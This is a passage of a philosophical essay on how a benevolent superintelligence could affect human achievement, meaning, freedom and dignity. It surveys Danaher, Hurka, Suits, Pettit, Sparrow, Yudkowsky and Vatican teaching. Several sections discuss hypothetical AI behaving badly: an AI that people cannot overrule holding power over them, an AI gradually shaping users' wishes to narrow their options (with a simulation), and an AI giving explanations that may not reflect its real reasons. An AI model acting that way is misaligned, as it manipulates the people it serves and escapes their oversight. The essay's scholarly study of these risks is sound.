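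He also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would be able to lift in two years' time. That would remove the suspense, and perhaps the audience. But a weightlifter who knew she could reach 80 kilos would still have to train to do it, so the prediction would harm sport as a contest more than as a personal project.

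The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning raises a harder problem. Hammerton explains that, on this theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value, and Bostrom admits that people in deep utopia could not meet this condition. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough for them to love and appreciate the good things around them, which utopia would make easier. He also suspects that their lives would be rich enough in other ways to make up for losing some meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how much enjoyment would make up for a given loss of meaning, so nobody can tell whether the trade is a good one.

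### The achievement gap

The philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a 2016 blog post about her book *Achievement*, she points out that climbing Everest counts but reaching the top by helicopter does not. Tying one's shoelaces isn't normally an achievement, but it is for a man with one arm. Competence requires that you "know what you're doing", as Bradford puts it in a quotation in Epoché Magazine, so a lucky guess in an exam doesn't count. The product does not have to be valuable, so crossing a finish line can count even though it does nobody any good in itself.

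Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, adapt this account to ask what AI does to people's jobs. They list four things that tend to make an achievement greater:

- the value of what the person produces
- how far the person, and not luck, brought it about
- what it cost in effort, time or stress
- how freely the person chose to do it

They argue that automation weakens the first three. A woman who used to build cars and now services the robots that build them is like a roadie, who makes the concert possible but doesn't play. Machines exist largely to save effort, so the work also demands less of people. Even supervisors lose some of the credit. The programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, built the machine but did not think of its winning moves. The fourth element, free choice, is mostly safe, and in the benevolent case it should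 even grow, because nobody would have to work for money.

Lucas Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that the thesis is ambiguous. Its weak version holds only that automation may cause achievement gaps. That could be true even if people found just as much to achieve elsewhere, as a typist who lost their job might by opening a restaurant. This is a good reply with today's technology, but a superintelligence could run the restaurant too. Danaher and Nyholm suggest hobbies, sport and family projects as other places to achieve things, but admit that automation could cause gaps there as well.

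### A researcher asks for a cure

Suppose a researcher sets out to cure a fatal disease. In one future, she finds the cure herself after twenty years. In another, a superintelligence arrives during her second year and gives her a cure the same afternoon she asks for one.

| What counts towards an achievement | Twenty years of research | One request |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | Very high | Very high, and eighteen years sooner |
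| Her part in bringing it about | Large | Almost none, since anyone could have asked |
| Cost to her | Much of her working life | A minute |
| Free choice | Yes | Yes |
| Difficulty | Great | None |
| Competence | She understands why the cure works | She needs to know only what to ask for |

The request fails on nearly everything except the value of the cure and her freedom to ask. Studying the cure afterwards until she understood it completely would make little difference. Understanding it might be a difficult achievement of its own, but she still would not have found the cure.

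The two futures differ in the value of the doing, and a rough calculation shows how one philosopher separates that from the value of the result. In *Games and the Good*, a paper in two parts by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, Hurka proposes a model, which he calls artificial but illustrative. Each goal that a person achieves, other than by luck, scores one point, plus another for every goal that she achieved as a means to it. Say the researcher had to identify a faulty protein and then design a molecule to block it, and each of these tasks required two earlier steps:

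- four early steps, at 1 point each: 4
- two middle tasks, at 3 points each: 6
- the cure, with six goals beneath it: 7
- total: 17

She scores at most 1 if she gets the cure by asking, but 10 if she does all the work and the final step fails. So by this measure a failed research programme adds more to her life than a successful request does. Hurka softens this a little, because he thinks that achieving a goal counts for more if the goal is good. In an example he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man devotes his life to preserving Venice. The man's life goes better if Venice survives, provided its survival depends crucially on his efforts. But the cure would not depend crucially on a researcher who was merely the first to ask for it.

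These points leave out what the cure is worth to patients. Anyone who considers the patients will prefer to ask the AI for it, and a researcher who refused to ask because she wanted to find the cure herself would be doing something terrible. Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, claims only that the value of a product, such as a cure for cancer, cannot account for the whole value of achieving it. People who accept that can still be delighted to have the cure in an afternoon.

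The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, is impatient with people who think the loss outweighs the gain. He has had fits of dread about AI roughly once a week since ChatGPT appeared, and he agrees that working to meet other people's needs makes a person's own life better. But he thinks it is narcissistic to mourn the end of suffering because it leaves nobody to rescue. He also denies that being first matters. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life had gone any worse, since he still saved all those people.

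The example counts against the idea that discovery is valuable in itself. But it doesn't console the researcher, because Lederman says the good part of Fleming's life was saving people through his own work, and she has lost the chance to do that. He accepts that people could reasonably grieve over this loss. He compares it to the loss of the dying dialects in an Italian valley where his in-laws live, which have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. The old people regret losing the dialects but don't want to return to the days when they could not be sure of a meal.

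### Does it matter that the difficulty is optional?

Once a superintelligence can do something easily, any difficulty people face in doing it themselves is optional. Danaher and Nyholm warn that people cannot earn more praise just by making a task arbitrarily harder. A surgeon who operated with one hand behind his back would deserve less praise than usual. If all human effort were arbitrarily difficult in this way, achievement would more or less end.

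Bradford is more accepting of optional difficulty. She argues that difficult activity is good because it exercises the will, which she regards as one of the most characteristic human capacities. Many people bake their own bread when they could easily buy better. She thinks even washing clothes by hand in a basin has some value, although the person doing it usually has better things to do. A critic might reply that in the benevolent case nothing else would be urgent, so a great many people could end up spending their time on such chores.

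Some philosophers think that Bradford relies too heavily on difficulty. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that an activity can be an achievement because it fully exercises any of several human capacities, not only the will. Danaher and Nyholm remark that an opera by Mozart may be just as great an achievement even though he found it easier to write than a lesser composer would have. This helps the optimist, because a superintelligence that made life easier would not stop anyone from exercising imagination or understanding. The surgeon's trick is absurd because it puts a patient at risk for no reason, whereas an amateur who spends a year on a string quartet that an AI could have written in a morning harms nobody.

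### Projects that someone else could finish

The philosopher Susan Wolf's account of meaning helps to explain which projects would survive. For Wolf, meaning comes from being actively involved with things that we love and that are worth loving. As Danaher and Nyholm summarise it, a person must be passionate about her projects, and they must also be valuable from a point of view wider than her own.

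The researcher passes both tests. She cares about her patients, and their lives are worth caring about. But when the superintelligence arrives, her love for them gives her a reason to hand the project over to it. If she kept going by hand while people died, she would show that she loved the research more than the patients. After she hands it over, the patients' lives are as valuable as ever, but they no longer need anything from her.

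Compare her with a man who is slowly translating his grandmother's letters from Polish. An AI could give him a perfect translation in a second. That would complete his project if he only wants to know what the letters contain. But if he wants to get to know his grandmother by puzzling over her jokes and spelling mistakes, he still has to do the puzzling himself, because his own effort is part of the aim.

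So if someone else could complete a project at once, the project becomes worthless only when its point is the result. In that case, a loving person has a reason to let the other party do it. The optimist therefore has a good case for most hobbies and much art and learning, while the pessimist has a good case for most vocations, including medicine and farming. People tend to mention these vocations when they want to show that their lives have been useful.

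### A utopia of games

Bernard Suits explored a world with no useful work in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue whose hero is the idle grasshopper from Aesop's fable. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In Hurka's explanation, a game needs a goal that makes sense outside the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. It also needs rules that forbid the easiest ways of reaching that goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. Finally, the player must accept those rules because they make the game possible. A rich man who harvests by hand for fun might therefore be playing a game, but not a farmer who does so because he can't afford a machine.

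In Suits's utopia people have everything they need, so every obstacle is unnecessary. Suits concluded that people would spend their lives playing games, including activities that nobody now thinks of as games. For example, one character could order a house by telepathy, but he takes up carpentry because it requires more skill.

The Grasshopper thinks a life of games is ideal, yet near the end he has a vision of how it fails. The carpenters and scientists of utopia decide that if their lives are merely games, those lives are hardly worth living. They tell themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and that old scientific problems need to be solved again. They come to see the computers as enemies and ban them. Eventually everyone forgets that the work was ever optional, and they can bear their life of games only as long as they don't know it is one.

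His fear is close to the one behind the redundancy argument, and everyday life gives mixed evidence about it. Golfers keep playing even though they know nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose book in praise of games came out in January 2026, was trying to master the yo-yo when Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* profiled him. But most golfers also have necessary work, such as a job or caring for a sick parent, and Nguyen has students to teach. If people enjoy games as a break from necessary work, that doesn't show how they would feel without any.

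Hurka argues that good games are valuable because they are difficult. Players who love the difficulty for its own sake add a further good, just as being pleased by someone's happiness is good in addition to the happiness. A long chess match may contain as complicated a chain of goals and sub-goals as a medical discovery. But unlike Suits, Hurka doesn't accept that games are the supreme good, since their results are trivial. He says we should admire Tiger Woods less than Nelson Mandela. If people in utopia could cure diseases by pushing a button, they could still play at being doctors and go through the same procedures, but their lives would lack the good of actually curing someone. Hurka adds that such a world could still be better on balance than any world where effort is useful. A perfect world also has no room for compassion towards people in real pain, but nobody thinks we should keep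 the pain to make compassion possible.

Some philosophers think that Suits's utopia is incoherent. Melanie Erspamer and Michael Ridge point out that his games require inefficiency, which, as he defined it, could not exist in a utopia without scarcity. By his own definition, utopia would have no games. They suggest ways to repair the theory, and the problem looks more like a flaw in a definition than a reason to expect that people with plenty of everything could not play games.

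Tasioulas, in his half of the paper with Hurka, disagrees with Hurka and holds that the main value of games is play, with achievement second. *Games and the Good Life* argues that neither man is exactly right. If Tasioulas is even roughly right, redundancy threatens games much less than it threatens work, because people can play without trying to achieve anything, as two children do when they splash each other in a paddling pool.

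### Being needed and being wanted

The philosopher Dan Williams is more worried about what redundancy would do to relationships. In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, he predicts that AI will have its greatest effects through tools that serve human interests "too well", and that it will make people depend less on one another. He calls this story speculative.

A new father rings his mother at midnight because the baby won't stop crying. A man borrows his neighbour's ladder to clear a gutter and stays for a beer. If an AI can calm the father and a robot can clear the gutter, both men are better off that day, and neither has done anything wrong. But the calls and visits also kept people in touch without anyone having to decide to keep in touch for its own sake. After a few years of such improvements, the mother and the neighbour might have little idea what anyone would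 want them for.

The best reply is that people can want someone without needing her. They can prefer that she do something even though it would get done without her. A mother puts her son's drawing on the fridge because he made it, not because she needed a drawing. Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the most likely places for purpose to survive, because part of what people value is their connection with one particular person. He thought something would be lost if a robot replaced a parent, even if nobody noticed. He also mentioned priests, prostitutes and politicians as workers whose customers might insist on a human being.

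This reply is more than a consolation, because it shows that AI could never make people completely redundant. If a girl wants her own father at her school play, no machine can take his place. He is needed, though only because she wants him there. Being needed is also less attractive in practice than it sounds. Someone who gets up four times a night to look after a relative with dementia is badly needed, but might much prefer to be wanted without being needed.

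But people can stop wanting someone more easily than they can stop needing her. Need keeps families and colleagues together through quarrels and dull years, and some friendships begin only because two people had no choice about working together. Need also spreads company more fairly. People invite a bad-tempered plumber in, offer him tea and thank him because their boiler is broken. If machines fix the boilers, nobody may ring him at all, while charming people may hardly notice the change.

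AI could also compete with people to be wanted by others. Lederman reports Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might give up raising their children, because a machine would never lose its temper and it would be selfish to get in the way. Lederman is not sure. He thinks that the needs involved are often small, and that the value of looking after each other might outweigh a robot's greater skill. That seems right about a bedtime story, which a father can read badly without doing any harm, but less clearly right about comforting a frightened teenager, if her father would not know what to say and a machine could help her.

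## The view that a kind guardian still takes away control of one's life

Suppose the father comforts his frightened daughter himself, as he wanted, and the machine doesn't interfere. If the machine could have stopped him, and nobody could have stopped the machine, he was free to look after his own child only because something more powerful chose to leave him alone. Some philosophers think he has already lost something important, however kind the machine is and however rarely it interferes.

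This argument is about people's standing, meaning their position in relation to whoever has power over them. It could be right even if nobody minded being outthought and everyone had plenty of useful work, because people can do useful work while someone else controls their lives.

### The slave of a kind master

The argument takes its idea of freedom from republicanism, a tradition that began in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Philip Pettit, its leading modern philosopher, asks readers of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) to think how they feel when their welfare depends on someone else's decision and they have no way to challenge it. Whoever holds that power is a *dominus*, Latin for master, even if he never uses the power.

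On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary in this sense if the person affected has no control over it, even if it isn't random.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of slaves whose master generally means well. The law lets him whip them whenever he likes, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is just the absence of interference, these slaves are fairly free, and one who learns to read his master's moods and please him becomes freer still. Republican philosophers think this slave has only become better at living with a master. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

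Critics reply that republicans are only asking for security against interference, described obscurely. But the slaves of an exceptionally kind master have that security and still have a master. Republicans therefore want to reduce the master's power, whereas the old advice books for princes tried to improve the ruler's character. This is awkward for AI safety, because much of the field similarly tries to give AI a good character.

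Domination comes in degrees, though, and a benevolent superintelligence would free many people from human masters. A woman who stays with a bullying husband because he pays the rent could leave, and so could a worker who puts up with his boss because he needs the wages. A republican has to weigh these gains against domination by one much more powerful guardian.

### Why friendliness might not be enough

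In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this would be a disaster even with the kindest owners. Morgan Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) breaks Sparrow's argument into steps, roughly as follows.

1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free under domination, so people should not want anything to dominate them.
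3. Anything with the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, whether or not it ever does so.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

If friendliness helps anywhere, it should help at step 4. Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Even if it asked people what they wanted and carried out their decisions, like a good civil service, they would not control it. Citizens control a government because they can overthrow it as a last resort, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that resisted. Sparrow doubts that designers could make it incapable of acting against human interests, and he also doubts that a machine with such limits would be a genuine agent.

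His doubt about agency does not help his argument much. Luck points out that a decent person cannot want to torture a child for fun but is still an agent. If the machine weren't an agent, it could hardly be a master, just as a mountain range restricts where people can go but doesn't dominate them. The suspected master would then be whoever designed the machine's limits.

Luck's main test of Sparrow's argument is to replace the AI with God. God could also interfere at will, and nobody could vote him out, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God does not exist. Some people will happily accept that. For the others, Luck describes two futures in which humanity grows decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. The slaughter goes ahead in the future where the AI cannot act against human interests, but an AI that can do so stops the attack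 in the other. Luck prefers the AI that can intervene. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while something wise and good can still step in when that is right.

Luck compares this with bringing up children, because parents dominate small children and ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a republican answer, that family life is valuable as a whole but the law improved it by giving children rights against their parents. Children also grow up and leave home, whereas a superintelligent guardian might never give up control. Luck makes a good case that the benefits of domination can outweigh its harms, but he does not show that it is harmless. His example also supports a power to prevent massacres, which is much narrower than a power over everything, just as a constitutional court's power to strike down laws is narrower than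 the power to run a country.

### Becoming a receiver of benefits

Sparrow's argument would apply on the first day of the benevolent case, before anyone had changed their habits. Danaher's *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* describes a slower loss, which he thinks AI far short of superintelligence could cause. He distinguishes moral agents, who can take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, who can suffer or benefit but don't set their own moral goals. A healthy adult is both, while a baby is only a patient.

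Danaher accepts that adults would keep their status as agents, but he suggests that agency is like a muscle that wastes away without exercise. He argues that liberal democracies depend on people acting as responsible agents, and that AI will reduce both the need and the desire to do so. People would then come to live mainly as recipients of benefits.

Losing one outlet for agency is usually harmless. A woman whose car drives itself, for example, can give more attention to her children in the back. Danaher therefore has to show that people could lose the main outlets at the same time, and he considers work, government and personal life. At work, machines replace people, and a basic income replaces their wages but makes them recipients rather than earners. In government, officials approve recommendations they can't assess. In personal life, software already picks people's dates and prompts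 them to exercise, and it could take over more of the thinking that builds courage and perseverance. A retired man might then have his income, health and social life pleasantly arranged for him and have no complaints, but be unable to remember the last time something happened because he decided it should.

Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, objects that Danaher has shown only that people will be tempted to rely on AI too much. Many might resist the temptation. Chan cites Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give users any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Many readers say they would not plug in, because they want to live their own lives and not just enjoy them.

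But people are good at noticing a momentous choice like whether to enter the experience machine, and they may not notice thousands of small choices to let an assistant book the dentist or draft a difficult email to a brother. Accepting the help is sensible each time. Still, Chan is right that Danaher gives little evidence about how far people would go. A later section covers studies of users who hand their judgement over to AI.

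### The extra lion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made a different complaint in his 2008 essay *Amputation of Destiny*, about the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Its human citizens live in perfect health for about four hundred years and have everything they need, while superintelligent machines called Minds run the major ships and population centres. The Culture is close to the benevolent case. Boucher and McAvan (2026) note in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have all said they favour Banks's fiction.

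Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children join the war against the White Witch, but Aslan was already leading the army and he defeats her, so the children hardly affect the outcome. Yudkowsky thinks the Minds' presence puts the Culture's humans in the same position. A law that stopped the Minds from interfering would go some way towards satisfying Pettit, but Yudkowsky would still object to their presence, since he says explicitly that their meddling isn't the trouble.

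Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth and freedom with and without higher beings nearby, and to say which they would prefer. He expects that people might prefer to remain the main characters. Banks wrote that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was the urge not to feel useless, which its people meet by helping less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky finds this unconvincing, because the Minds could help those civilisations better and faster. He writes that humans "need to be needed", and that roles invented to give them meaning don't meet that need.

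This overlaps with the redundancy argument, but Yudkowsky also cares about who decides what humanity will become. He does not want to forbid minds greater than ours, but he would like people to grow into them gradually. If possible, he would build the first superintelligence without consciousness, so that it would not take the leading role from people. A reader replied that some people would want to grow very fast, and that the first to do so would overshadow everyone else.

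It is also doubtful that many people have ever been main characters in this sense. A shepherd in 1300 had no say in where humanity was heading, and presumably gave it little thought. But he had a leading part in his own life and his village's, and a Mind could take that from him only by getting much more involved in daily life than Aslan usually does.

### An AI that serves intentions and narrows them

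A guardian could respect every choice people make and still change what they choose. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this could happen with an AI that understands people's intentions perfectly, never lies and has no hidden aims. They complain that safety researchers tend to treat human intentions as fixed. In practice, an AI's advice affects what people want, which in turn affects its later advice. Simple, predictable people are also easier to satisfy, so an AI that tries to satisfy people has a reason to make them simpler.

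They define a person's agency by the worthwhile goals open to her. Each goal counts for more if it would do more for her well-being and if she is better able to achieve it:

agency = f(goal₁) + f(goal₂) + …

Simply adding up the values of a person's goals can mislead, as they recognise. Suppose a woman has four goals worth 5 each, and an AI raises one of them to 30 while closing off the rest. Her total rises from 20 to 30 although she has lost three of her four options. They therefore add a penalty for goals that lose value. As written, the penalty multiplies whatever value a goal has left, so it has no effect once that value reaches zero.

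They ran three simple simulations to show how options might disappear. In the first, an imaginary person picks at random among four actions, all equally good on average, while an AI watches and tries to learn which is best.

| Reward | Chance of getting it | Average reward per try | Share of the time the AI ranked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 31% |
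| 100 | 1% | 1 | 18% |

After each try, the AI moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just seen. One lucky win of 100 lifts an estimate of 1 to about 11, and the estimate takes a while to fall. As a result, the AI keeps favouring some options even though none is better than the others.

The second simulation has no AI, and the value of each action drifts at random. Over 10,000 choices, the person keeps using all four actions. The third simulation adds an AI that recommends whichever action it thinks she values most, and each recommendation makes that action slightly more valuable to her. This effect is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet by the end she almost always picks the same action. Her total reward is much higher than without the AI.

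A rough calculation shows how such a small nudge can matter. Suppose each random influence pushes an action's value up or down by 1. After 10,000 pushes, most have cancelled out, and the value has typically moved by about 100. But 10,000 nudges of 0.005 in the same direction add up to 50, half that amount. When Mitelut and his colleagues let the AI know only the person's original values, she still lost her options, but more slowly. A hard limit on the nudging preserved her options much better.

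The simulation shows that steady influence can narrow someone's choices even when the adviser is honest and well informed. But it assumes that recommending an action makes that action more valuable, and the main dispute is whether real advice does this. The simulated person can't get bored, ask a friend or notice that her choices have become repetitive. The simulated AI is a basic learning rule that doesn't account for people's liking for variety. The paper nevertheless calls it "provably likely" that superintelligent systems will find ways to change the nature of human choice, which is a far stronger claim than a model with four actions can support.

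In a comment on *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, an online summary of the paper, a reader objected that people value having good options, so an AI that learned human values would learn to preserve those options. The reply was that AI must protect agency as a separate priority, because human values are flexible and may change under pressure. The benevolent case does not settle this disagreement, because it assumes that the AI acts for people's good without saying what that good is. The simulated woman is doing very well if a person's good is getting as much as possible of what they want.

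### Doctors, courts and a drinks cupboard

People often hand over control without being dominated. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he holds the key on her terms. Similarly, an AI that keeps a man to his diet on his own instructions may not dominate him.

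Patients defer to doctors, but they can get a second opinion. Judges have wide discretion, but they give reasons and the losing side can appeal. Republican philosophers accept that officials need discretion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ask that officials justify their decisions in public, that everyone has an equal chance to object and that an impartial body hears the objections. Markets affect people's lives as much as any official does, but nobody chooses the market price of bread.

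An AI with billions of users might work more like a market than a monarch. One copy could help a man fight a planning application while another helped his neighbour get it approved, and neither copy would rule over them both. This is a serious objection to Sparrow, who writes as though there would be one master. But copies of the same model share the same judgement, and their maker may be able to alter them all overnight. Rival systems would be safer, since they could check each other. But people might then depend on the outcome of a contest they could not follow, and they would still not control their own lives, even if every system were kind.

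Delegation is also harmless only while people can take the power back. Andrea can, because she still knows how to pour a drink. A town that has let an AI run its water supply for forty years keeps the legal right to dismiss it, but may not have a single engineer who could take over. (Gradual disempowerment is the version of this problem that affects whole institutions.)

A right to object may also be of little use if people can't understand the reasons for a decision. Danaher imagines an official whose software advises her to refuse a welfare claim because of possible fraud. If she doesn't understand the software's reasons and has no way to question them, she is little more than a "rubber stamp". A superintelligence might have reasons that no human could follow. It could offer a simpler explanation, but people would have to take its word that the explanation reflected its real reasons.

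Few cancer patients can follow the research behind their treatment either. They manage because they can see whether they are getting better, and because other doctors check their doctor's work. People can also choose a goal without understanding how to achieve it. Villagers can decide that they would rather keep their valley than have a reservoir without knowing any hydrology. If the AI told them honestly what each choice would bring, they could have more control over such decisions than most citizens have ever had. They would still lack Sparrow's last resort, because their refusal would count only as long as the AI respected it.

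### When lost control demoralises, and when nobody feels it

The argument needs to explain why having a master would demoralise people, since someone can be under another's power without feeling demoralised. Sparrow expects people to pander to their guardian and live in fear of displeasing it. Pettit similarly says that people with human masters have to watch for their masters' whims. This seems less likely in the benevolent case, because a safe AI would treat rude people just as well as flatterers, and most people would probably notice after a few years.

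Losing every argument with an AI is a more plausible route to demoralisation. A woman wants to move to the coast, and her AI assistant gently explains why she would be lonely there. It is right, as it was about her last job and an earlier partner. Nobody ever overrules her, but after fifty such conversations she stops making plans without asking it first, and then mostly stops making them at all. She now feels unable to judge her own life and has no aims that seem her own, which is demoralisation as defined here. An AI with no power except to give good advice could do this to her. Her brother, who lives under the same AI but never thinks about its power, may be in excellent spirits.

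His good spirits would not reassure Mitelut and his colleagues. They describe a neuroscience theory in which the brain predicts the result of an action, compares the prediction with what happens, and produces a feeling of control when the two match. The feeling was a good guide to actual control while people's own efforts caused most of the matches. If an AI quietly arranged for everything to turn out as people expected, they could feel completely in control when they were not.

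One critic of Banks, in *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, says that the Culture keeps its citizens in a sugar bowl without their realising it. Another, in The New Atlantis, says that the Culture uses its language to train people in the correct opinions, so they might struggle to phrase a complaint. Such people would not score as demoralised on a questionnaire.

Whether a kind guardian wrongs people who don't feel their loss of control depends on whether a wrong has to be felt. A painter whose rich father secretly buys all her pictures through a gallery may be happy and think she is making her own way. If she found out, she would probably be humiliated, and angry about the years before she knew as well as the years to come. Her anger is a good reason to think he had wronged her all along. The example also shows how an unfelt loss of control could quickly demoralise people once they discover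 it.

The same test is harder to apply to a whole population. If people learned how much of their lives an AI had arranged and were furious, that would be strong evidence that they had been wronged. If they didn't mind, they might have sensibly judged that the arrangement was good for them, or the AI might have shaped their wishes for so long that their approval was no longer good evidence that the arrangement was acceptable.

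## The view that human worth never depended on being cleverest

The case against the worry about superintelligence starts from the claim that people's worth never came from being clever, so they can't lose it when something cleverer arrives. If a painter's father secretly bought her pictures, she would have good reason to be angry even if they were terrible. He owed her the truth because she is a person, whatever her talent. Defenders of this view add that most people already live happily without being the best at anything.

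### Dignity and price

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, from things that have a dignity, which have no equivalent. A family whose kettle breaks can buy another, and they are better off if the new one boils faster, but no cleverer girl could make up for the death of their daughter.

Kant also sorted human qualities in this way. He thought that skill and hard work have a market price, and that wit and a lively imagination have another kind of price because people enjoy them. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. Kant therefore gave only a price to most of the abilities in which a superintelligence would surpass people. A comedian may lose bookings to a machine that writes better jokes, but he can still keep his promises, and other people are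 still obliged to keep their promises to him.

In a private note from the 1760s, Kant admitted that he had once believed knowledge alone made humanity honourable, and that he had despised ordinary people who knew nothing. He wrote that reading Jean-Jacques Rousseau had set him right.

The United Nations adopted a similar idea in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Article 1 says that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. Article 2 gives everyone the same rights "without distinction of any kind", which plainly covers intelligence, although it isn't among the examples listed. A person's right to a fair trial, for example, doesn't depend on how clever they are. The drafters gave no one a higher rank for reasoning well, even though Article 1's description of human beings as endowed with reason and conscience might suggest that more reason brings more dignity.

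A being of greater intellect would leave this standing intact because people don't win it in a contest. When a faster runner joins a race, everyone behind her drops a place, but when an immigrant becomes a citizen, nobody else becomes less of one. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of anyone else's person or property. (Jefferson owned slaves when he wrote this, so the principle is evidently easier to accept than to live by.)

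In Darwall's terms, this argument defends recognition self-respect but does not address appraisal self-respect. A translator may have to admit that the machine translates better, but its skill gives her no reason to let anyone treat her as less than a person.

### Could a machine outrank people morally?

Most people think that humans have a higher moral status than rats, meaning that others have stronger duties to humans. They often justify this by what human minds can do. A superintelligence might exceed people in these abilities by as much as people exceed rats, and by the same reasoning it would have a higher moral status than people. That would be worse than being surpassed at physics, because it would threaten recognition self-respect, the respect people have for themselves as beings with full moral standing. Human moral standing would no longer be full if there were a higher level.

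The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that there is no moral status higher than personhood. He was writing about people with enhanced minds, but his argument also applies to machines. He thinks personhood is a threshold, and that anyone who can be accountable for reasons crosses it. This means being able to explain one's actions to others and to change course when they have a good objection. A driver who passes her test without a mistake gets the same licence as one who barely passes. Similarly, beings much wiser and kinder than us would deserve more admiration, but they would have no stronger right to life.

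Buchanan's critics imagine beings who are always impartial when they should be, understand their own motives and almost never give in to temptation. Such beings might think that humans fail at morality much as humans think dogs do, and draw a second line at reliable moral agency. Buchanan can answer that even an unreliable moral agent is a moral agent, which a dog is not. But humans chose where to draw his line, and they drew it just below themselves. There may also be a higher capacity that we can't imagine, just as a mouse presumably can't imagine what a promise is.

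Some people object to human enhancement because they fear that higher beings would reduce ordinary people's "immunity to permissible harm". Thomas Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's response to this objection fails, though he thinks it can be answered another way. Scientists may kill rats, but not people, to develop a medicine. If something had higher moral status than people, it might be permissible to sacrifice a person for its sake. This wouldn't happen if the AI acted for people's good, but people might still find it humiliating to learn that others could rightly sacrifice them.

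Cleverness is unlikely to be what would raise a being to this higher status. No decent hospital would treat a physicist before a cleaner because the physicist reasons better. Moral ability is a more promising candidate, but a saint and a cheat are equally entitled to an ambulance. Buchanan's critics could reply that the moral difference between saints and cheats is too small for us to draw conclusions about a much larger one. They may be right, but the larger difference would then have to involve some capacity that nobody has yet described convincingly.

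Another approach is to stop ranking beings. Anything that can feel would matter morally, and how we should treat it would depend on what it stood to gain or lose. Nothing would then rank above people, though they would have to give up the claim to rank above other animals, such as rats. A machine that felt nothing might have no moral status, however intelligent it was.

### The image of God

If dignity depends on being accountable for reasons, it is unclear why a newborn or someone with advanced dementia has it. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI by two Vatican departments, avoids this problem. It holds that a person's worth "does not depend on possessing specific skills" or on intellectual achievement, because it comes from being created in the image of God. It applies this to unborn children, unconscious people and old people who are suffering. If someone in a coma has full dignity,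 people cannot lose theirs by being less intelligent than a machine.

They also warn against treating human intelligence and AI as nearly the same, because people may then start to value one another by the work they can do. In their view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body and the emotions. A craftsman uses it when he sees a shape in a block of wood that others would miss, and so does a friend who knows the right thing to say. People can learn from an illness or a sunset, whereas a machine has only data to work with. They add that AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships.

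The word "currently" is a weakness, because people who took comfort in what AI can't do would have to keep checking whether it still couldn't. The argument from creation in God's image doesn't depend on AI's limits, so it is the more useful of the two if AI becomes superintelligent.

Religious believers also have long experience of living with the idea of a superior mind. Christians believe that God knows everything, and medieval theologians thought that angels were cleverer than people too. Churchgoers don't seem to feel stupid as a result. But God doesn't usually do everyday mental tasks for them or answer questions their relatives might have asked them, so their example is better evidence about believing in a greater mind than about being outdone by one several times a day.

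Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. According to the Vatican's announcement, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's defence of industrial workers' rights. The date links human dignity with work, which Catholic teaching values for more than wages. Pope Francis wrote in 2015 that work is part of the meaning of life on this earth. So a Catholic can be certain that a bricklayer whose work is no longer needed has as much worth as before, and still think he has lost something important.

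### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

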